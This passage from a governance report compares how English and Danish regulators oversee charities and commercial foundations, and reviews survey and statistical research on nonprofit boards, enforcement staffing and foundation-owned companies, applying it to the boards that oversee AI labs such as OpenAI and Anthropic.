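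The Commission has better information than most American attorneys general. It requires charities to report serious incidents, and auditors have a duty to report matters such as fraud. In 2025–26 it opened 3,599 incident reports and 398 reports from auditors and examiners. It also received 594 reports from whistleblowers, but trustees who speak up are poorly protected. In February 2026 an employment tribunal confirmed that charity trustees cannot bring whistleblowing claims if they suffer retaliation for speaking up.

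### Whether it can act against neglect

The Commission counts a failure to act as mismanagement if it may put beneficiaries at risk or cause the misuse of resources, even if nobody made money from it. In 2025–26 it issued official warnings to two Church of England charities because trustees who knew of allegations against a bishop had not let their full boards assess the risk. It also told the Archbishops' Council, one of the Church's central bodies, that its 2028 target for passing legislation on independent safeguarding was too late.

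Neither step removed anyone. But if a charity doesn't fix the breach named in an official warning, that failure counts as misconduct, which is one of the two grounds for removal. This gives the regulator a way to escalate that Pennsylvania's attorney general lacked at Hershey, where the board's neglect led to a series of agreements about procedures.

If a guardian body were an English charity and approved every AI model after ten minutes' discussion, the Commission could ask whether its members had read the safety reports, taken advice and declared their conflicts of interest. It could warn them, and open an inquiry if they ignored the warning. To remove them, it would still have to show that removal was necessary or desirable to protect the charity's property or ensure its proper use. The votes attached to a guardian body's shares are arguably property, but no case has settled this.

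The Commission almost certainly wouldn't decide whether the models were safe. Its chief executive said in December 2025 that it shouldn't "second guess" trustees who make hard financial decisions lawfully. The tribunal in Potanin's case approved an earlier ruling that the Commission will seldom have grounds to challenge a choice that trustees made carefully and gave reasons for.

The Charity Commission comes closest to judging substance when trustees say something inflammatory. In July 2025 it reported that it had disqualified a trustee of a Nottingham charity for three years over a sermon, finding that the sermon did not further the charity's purposes. It had also disqualified Gary Mond over social media posts, but he won his appeal in the First-tier Tribunal (*Gary Mond v The Charity Commission for England and Wales*, 2025).

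### Denmark's commercial foundations

In England, the regulator still treats a charity that controls a company mainly as a charity, while Denmark has a separate law for foundations that run businesses. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) describes a Danish foundation as a legal entity with no outside owner, whose founder has irrevocably given up the assets and whose board governs independently of the founder. The law on commercial foundations, *Lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, applies if the foundation does business itself or controls a company. It requires a purpose that the foundation can pursue for many years, but the purpose needn't be charitable.

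This would suit the AI labs' guardian bodies better than charity law does. The OpenAI Foundation would probably qualify through its control of OpenAI's board. Anthropic's trust, which is not a charity, might qualify too, although it owns little besides one share.

The supervisor is the Danish Business Authority, a government agency. An older page on the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark* also lists the Civil Affairs Agency, part of the justice ministry. The Business Authority's main powers concern the points at which American law leaves a self-perpetuating board alone:

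- **Removal.** Board members must leave if they go bankrupt, behave in a way that makes them unworthy of the seat, become too ill to serve or prove plainly unfit. The authority can remove those who stay. Unfitness could in principle cover a member who neglects the purpose, but the word suggests an extreme case, not a poor record.
- **Vacancies.** The authority can appoint members if the charter's own method fails.
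- **The charter.** A board cannot amend it without the authority's permission, and changing the purpose is hardest of all.
- **Independence.** The founder and people close to the founder may not form a majority of the board without the authority's consent.

Denmark also has a code of good governance that foundations must either follow or explain why they don't. The board reports on this every year, as Lauritzen Fonden's *Statutory report on foundation governance* (2024) shows. Under the code, the report should state whether each board member is independent, and members who have served more than twelve years normally don't count as independent.

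An older report by Bygningsfonden Den Blå Planet, the foundation behind the building of Denmark's national aquarium, includes a recommendation that most members of a foundation's board should not also sit on the board of a company it controls. At OpenAI, nine of the foundation's eleven board members do. A Danish OpenAI Foundation could keep that arrangement, but it would have to justify it publicly every year.

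A board that departs from the code faces no automatic penalty. According to *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a guide by the law firm HjulmandKaptain, the authority may question a board that gives no good reason for departing, and may perhaps order it to comply if the legal conditions for an order are met.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which has a little over a quarter of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes. The foundation's board mostly elects its own members. In 2025, after disappointing sales and a large fall in the share price, Novo Nordisk changed its chief executive.

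The company's directors then wanted to add a few people with particular skills to the board and otherwise preserve continuity, while the foundation wanted a much wider change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. In October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and six independent directors would not stand for re-election. Four directors elected by employees stayed, as did Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings.

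On November 14, shareholders elected the replacements, 24 days after the company called the meeting. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk who already chaired the foundation. One nominee dropped out, and the foundation left the incoming Novo Nordisk board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026.

The old directors left because they knew they would lose a vote, so the foundation never had to remove them. Jesse Fried expects an investor override to affect guardians in the same way, even if investors never use it.

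The outgoing board was in effect the first critic, since it had argued for continuity. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* called the dispute a disagreement over strategy. Other shareholders worried about independence. All the departing shareholder-elected directors were independent, the only shareholder-elected director who stayed works for the foundation's investment company, and the foundation's chair now also chairs the company's board. Sørensen partly conceded the point, telling investors that he would stay for two or three years and that this was not the governance "we want for the future", according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

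The foundation did not need the Danish Business Authority's approval to change Novo Nordisk's directors. The authority supervises the foundation, and choosing a company's directors is an ordinary use of the foundation's shares. The foundation's own board, which made the decision, kept its seats. If its judgement turns out to be poor, Novo Nordisk's other shareholders and staff cannot vote it out, and the authority could remove its members only for something much worse than a bad choice of directors.

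The Novo Nordisk Foundation's self-perpetuating board used its votes and within a month had the company board it wanted, which OpenAI's directors could not achieve in 2023. But the foundation exists partly to give the company a stable base, and in 2025 it was asking for better commercial results. Staff and investors wanted those too, so nobody had a reason to leave in protest. A guardian body that replaced directors to hold back a profitable product would meet much more resistance.

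### Compared with American practice

The largest difference between the US and British systems is that a US attorney general usually has to go to court to remove a trustee, while the Charity Commission can act first and the trustee has to appeal. That is why the Commission could restrict Potanin's charity in a day, while the Bishop Estate's trustees stayed in office for 21 months after the first public accusations. But a charity may spend years under temporary control before a tribunal reviews the Commission's reasons.

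The three countries differ more in their procedures for removing trustees than in their grounds for doing so. In all three, the easiest cases involve money, dishonesty or a trustee who cannot serve, and none of the regulators has a general power to replace a board that pursues its purpose lawfully but badly.

The British and Danish regulators are unelected, but both depend on politicians. The Danish authority belongs to a ministry. In Britain, the culture secretary appoints the chair of the Charity Commission, and the Treasury provides most of the Commission's money. An interim chair filled the post for eight months in 2025. The Potanin case also began with a minister's decision to impose sanctions. About a month earlier, the Foreign Office had told the Commission in confidence that it was considering them. The Commission and the tribunal applied their own legal tests, but they would have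 found no misconduct without the sanctions.

The parliamentary ombudsman and the courts also check the regulator. In March 2026 the High Court refused to let the Charity Commission challenge the ombudsman's criticism of how it had handled two cases. The judge agreed with the ombudsman that the Commission had failed to show evidence of its risk assessments.

Founders can largely choose which of these systems applies to them. The tribunal held it against Potanin that he had chosen to put his charity under English law. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to incorporate in Delaware.

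## Surveys and statistics on boards, enforcers and foundation-owned companies

The boards of the Bishop Estate and OpenAI are well documented because something went wrong at both. Researchers know about ordinary boards mainly from questionnaires, staff counts and company accounts.

### How ordinary boards choose and check their members

The best survey of American nonprofit boards dates from 2005, when the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, mailed a questionnaire to charities picked at random within each of several groups. Francie Ostrower, who ran the study, used more than 5,100 replies in the institute's report, *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*.

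Boards most often recruited friends and acquaintances of their members, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Boards that relied on this did worse at every part of the job except fundraising, but it isn't clear that recruiting friends was the cause. Friends may be reluctant to question one another, but a weak board may also have nobody else to recruit, since 70% of charities said qualified members were difficult to find. If friends do make worse boards, that fits the arithmetic of drift, in which a board goes wrong most often when all its candidates come through one person.

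Among executive directors, 52% called their board very active in financial oversight, but only 17% said the same about monitoring the board's own performance, the lowest figure for any of the eight tasks that Nonprofit Law Blog lists. Even 17% is probably too high, because charities volunteered to take part and reported on themselves, which Ostrower warned tends to make boards look better than they are (according to Nonprofit Law Blog). She also found that 71% of charities did not require board members to disclose their financial interests in businesses that dealt with the charity. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that there was "a disturbing level of insularity" among nonprofit boards.

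BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, has newer figures but a weaker method. For its *2017 National Index of Nonprofit Board Practices* (2017), it invited 22,708 chief executives and board chairs who had signed up to its own network. Its 2026 survey, which closed in August, was open to any chief executive or chair who wanted to answer, according to BoardSource's *Survey collection*. People who care about governance are presumably more likely to reply, so these surveys are a poor guide to how common good practice is. In 2024, nonprofits still found it difficult to recruit board members, for lack of interested people, skills and time, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey*. This BoardSource result is easier to believe because Ostrower's random sample also found recruitment difficult.

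In a June 2026 survey by C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group, 75% of the grant-making foundations surveyed had board term limits, most often three consecutive three-year terms. Magnum used the same nine-year limit to disqualify the chair of Ben & Jerry's. Term limits remove members who have stopped working, but they don't change who picks the replacements.

C3 reports that board self-assessment is now widespread among foundations. An American Alliance of Museums survey found that 70% of museum boards had never done a formal written one. Carman and Millesen (2023) recommend the practice in *Using Self-Assessments to Improve Board Performance and Build Nonprofit Capacity*, based on data from 156 nonprofits. But those data are boards' opinions of themselves, so a captured board could rate itself highly.

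### Takeovers of nonprofit hospitals

A nonprofit has no shares to buy, but another organisation can still take over its management. Hospitals are a good place to measure how often this happens, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals do much the same work. Hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year and about 2.8% of similar nonprofit ones, according to the Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership*. Many more chief executives and directors left after an acquisition, so a takeover threatens the people in charge.

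*Control Without Ownership*, by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, found that nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were half as likely as for-profit ones to be bought or to close. This looks like entrenchment, but the hospitals' missions may explain some of it. A hospital that loses money by treating poor patients may be doing what its founders wanted.

### How many people enforce charity law

Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, made the first systematic count of the officials who oversee American charities. Working for the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School, they surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 and interviewed officials at 39 of them. They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 states and territories.

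That is an average of about seven per jurisdiction, but a few large offices employ most of the people. Fifteen of the 48 jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, another ten had fewer than three, and only nine had ten or more. In a small office, the one person who handles charities may also handle consumer complaints.

When Lott and colleagues asked officials what they worked on most, 62% of the offices named fundraising abuses and 36% named governance, which includes boards that serve themselves or have handed all authority to an executive. Offices reported writing to charities (98%), reaching settlements (88%) and going to court for remedies such as injunctions (79%). The survey did not count cases, so these figures don't show how often offices use each tool.

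Officials often have a reason to act quietly. Lott and colleagues point out that an attorney general has to protect a charity's assets as well as enforce the law, and publicity about a violation may drive donors away. Officials may also hear too late about a change to a nonprofit's articles of incorporation, where founders usually put the mission. Only 14% of the attorneys general's offices in the study required notice of such amendments.

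There seems to be no newer count. In 2018 the Urban Institute reanalysed the same data and found that states with more staff used a wider range of enforcement and outreach. Its *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* cautions that the data did not include how much enforcement each state did. The institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* page lists later work, including an index of how broad each state's rules are and a 2025 brief on nonprofits' contact with regulators, but no new staff survey.

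Lott and colleagues promised the offices confidentiality, so their figures don't show how many people worked on charities in Delaware or California. Both states found the resources to examine OpenAI's restructuring. The shortage of staff probably matters more for a guardian body that gets little attention than for one in the news every week.

### Whether stricter rules change behaviour

Desai and Yetman (2015), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, tested whether state rules for nonprofits make a difference, since they might not if hardly anyone enforces them. They scored each state's rules and compared the scores with what nonprofits did. Where the provisions for detecting and punishing misbehaviour by managers were stronger, charities spent more on their charitable work, foundations paid out more, and managers earned less.

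In a 2005 version of the paper, Desai and Yetman found that stricter limits on insiders taking a nonprofit's money were associated with higher charitable spending and payouts, while stricter reporting requirements were associated with lower pay for insiders. Reporting may have this effect because managers are embarrassed by a salary that anyone can look up, even if no official ever does.

The comparison is between states, and states with strict charity laws may also have better newspapers, richer donors or more careful lawyers, which could explain some of the difference. It also measures money, which doesn't show whether a board is serving its purpose. A charity can spend a great deal on programmes its founders would not have wanted, and a guardian body can be frugal and still approve every unsafe model. The effect of disclosure is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies, because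 publishing trustees' votes would cost little and doesn't depend on a regulator having time to read them.

### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Denmark has the closest thing to a large sample of guardian bodies, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies. Typically, a founder gave the business to a foundation late in life, and the foundation's board has chosen its own members since.

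*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. Using a standard method that allows for companies still in business when the study ended, it estimated that about 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others.

Much of that gap may come from which companies get into the sample. A typical founder sets up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore compared only companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, against 80% of the others. This is a better comparison, but founders presumably don't create foundations to preserve companies that are doing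 badly, so some of the advantage must predate foundation ownership.

A company that another firm bought could also count as not surviving, even if its factories and staff carried on. Foundations mostly refuse to sell, and often exist for that purpose, so part of the result is true almost by definition. When Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones, allowing for size and profits, the difference in how often companies disappeared was no longer statistically significant. For survival, having an owner who intends to stay may matter more than having a board that elects itself.

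In the study, managers of foundation-owned companies generally left less often than managers elsewhere, after allowing for the number of managers. But losses increased departures more at foundation-owned companies than at others, so a board that nobody can remove may still dismiss managers who lose money.

### Returns and the distance between two boards

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports no statistically significant difference in return on equity between Danish foundation-owned companies, which are run by people whom nobody can dismiss, and the companies they were compared with. From 1995 to 2002, the foundation-owned companies earned an average of 14.5%, against 12.4% for family-owned companies and 9.1% for those with scattered shareholders. From 2003 to 2008, they earned 11.1%, slightly less than the 12.7% for all listed companies.

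Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge flaws in the comparison. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the figures. Foundation-owned companies also find it hard to raise capital, so they may invest only in their best projects, which raises the average return but not necessarily the total profit.

Hansmann and Thomsen also dispute the best-known American evidence, Klick and Sitkoff's estimate that cancelling the Hershey sale cost the trust about $850 million. They reply that Hershey's shares did much better than the industry and the wider market over the four years around the sale attempt. Both claims can be true, because a company can do well and still be worth more to a buyer.

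They mainly wanted to know why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They scored 110 of them on six features, including whether the two boards had no more than two people in common, whether the foundation had its own address and whether the company's shares traded publicly. An earlier version of the work called what the score measures "managerial distance". Companies with the lowest score earned 3.3% on their assets, and those with the highest earned 12.6%. After allowing for size, age, industry and year, each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a lot when the average is 5%.

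The figures for board overlap are the most interesting for AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are near opposite ends of the scale.

| Foundation board members who are also directors or executives of the company | Share of the observations | Average return on assets | Comparable AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% | Anthropic |
| Some, up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% | |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% | |
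| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% | |
| Over 75%, but not all | 3% | 4.5% | OpenAI (nine of eleven) |
| All | 39% | 4.0% | |

Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared members keep a foundation informed without making it part of the management. On this view, OpenAI has far too much overlap and Anthropic may have slightly too little. But the rows are small, with about eight companies in the top one and about three in the one that matches OpenAI, and the averages aren't adjusted for company size. An observer without a vote, like Zico Kolter on OpenAI's company board, might keep the foundation informed without having divided loyalties, but the Danish data don't cover observers.

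It is harder to tell whether distance causes the profits. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect fell to almost nothing. They reasonably attribute this to companies' scores barely changing in five years, which left little to compare. Other results support their view that distance raises profits. Scores from 1998 predicted profits a decade later, while profits in 1998 predicted neither later profits nor higher scores. But they admit that a single year's profits are a noisy measure. The data are consistent with distance helping, but can't show that a company would earn more if it separated its boards.

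Companies whose foundation had its own chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less, which goes against the general pattern. Hansmann and Thomsen guess that someone who deals with the company full time may start to identify with it and lead the board to do the same. If so, giving a guardian body its own staff, as OpenAI's critics want, would not be enough to keep it independent.

### The Danish banks

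Hansmann and Thomsen left banks out of their statistics, mostly for accounting reasons, but the banks are probably the closest Danish parallel to a risky AI company. A 1988 law let savings associations become listed banks controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. There was a public scandal, and foundation directors got part of the blame for poor monitoring. The law had required most of a foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Denmark dropped that rule in 2011.

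Seventeen banks are too few to separate the effect of the overlap from the effect of the crisis. Another explanation, from Hansmann and Thomsen, is that the banks had no admired founder whose work the directors felt they were continuing. Still, the foundations could have restrained the banks' risky business and mostly didn't, whereas makers of beer and hearing aids seldom needed restraint.

### What carries over to an AI company

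The findings on recruitment probably carry over best to AI labs. Few people who understand advanced AI have no stake in it and want to be trustees, so a guardian body is likely to recruit through its members' contacts even more than a local charity does. The findings on self-assessment and scarce regulators seem to apply too, especially to Anthropic's trust, which no charity regulator oversees.

The findings on survival and profits carry over to AI labs much less. They do answer one investor objection by showing that self-electing boards don't usually ruin companies. But the typical Danish foundation exists to keep its company prosperous, so its directors seldom have to choose between the mission and the business, which is the only time a safety mandate matters.

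The same difference may explain why scholars disagree about boards without shareholders. Dent (2014), in *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders*, treats nonprofits as a warning, while Hansmann and Thomsen describe companies that do well under boards nobody can remove. A foundation's directors can tell from the company's annual profits whether they are failing. Most charities have no such measure, and neither does a board whose job is to prevent a disaster that may never come.

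Some of Hansmann and Thomsen's six features could hurt a guardian body. They think a listed share price helps because it keeps the company's performance in front of the foundation's directors. Listed companies in their sample earned 10.6% on assets, against 4.2% for the rest. Anthropic's trustees have had a share price to watch since November 2026. If it affects them the same way, it will help them notice lost revenue but not unsafe models.

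Foundation-owned companies also finance more of their assets with equity, about 52% against 42% at other companies. Thomsen and colleagues warn that the model suits businesses that can pay for much of their own growth. The leading AI companies can't do that yet and depend on outside money. Denmark may also be unusual. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, concludes from the international evidence that foundation ownership needs a climate of good governance to succeed.

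The Danish foundations' boards are also not all self-perpetuating. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, and employees elect some members at about a fifth of the foundations. Companies earned roughly 2.5 percentage points more when someone with the founder's surname sat on the foundation's board. Part of the foundations' good record may therefore come from boards that others help choose.

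None of these studies measured mission drift. Block (2020) notes that research on foundation-owned companies has focused mostly on accounting performance, and charitable spending, which Desai and Yetman measured, is only a rough substitute. To measure drift, someone would have to take hundreds of organisations, including those that closed, read what each founder wrote, and judge whether the board's decisions decades later still fit it. Until somebody does that, there is no observed rate to compare with the 16% and 70% calculated in the drift model.
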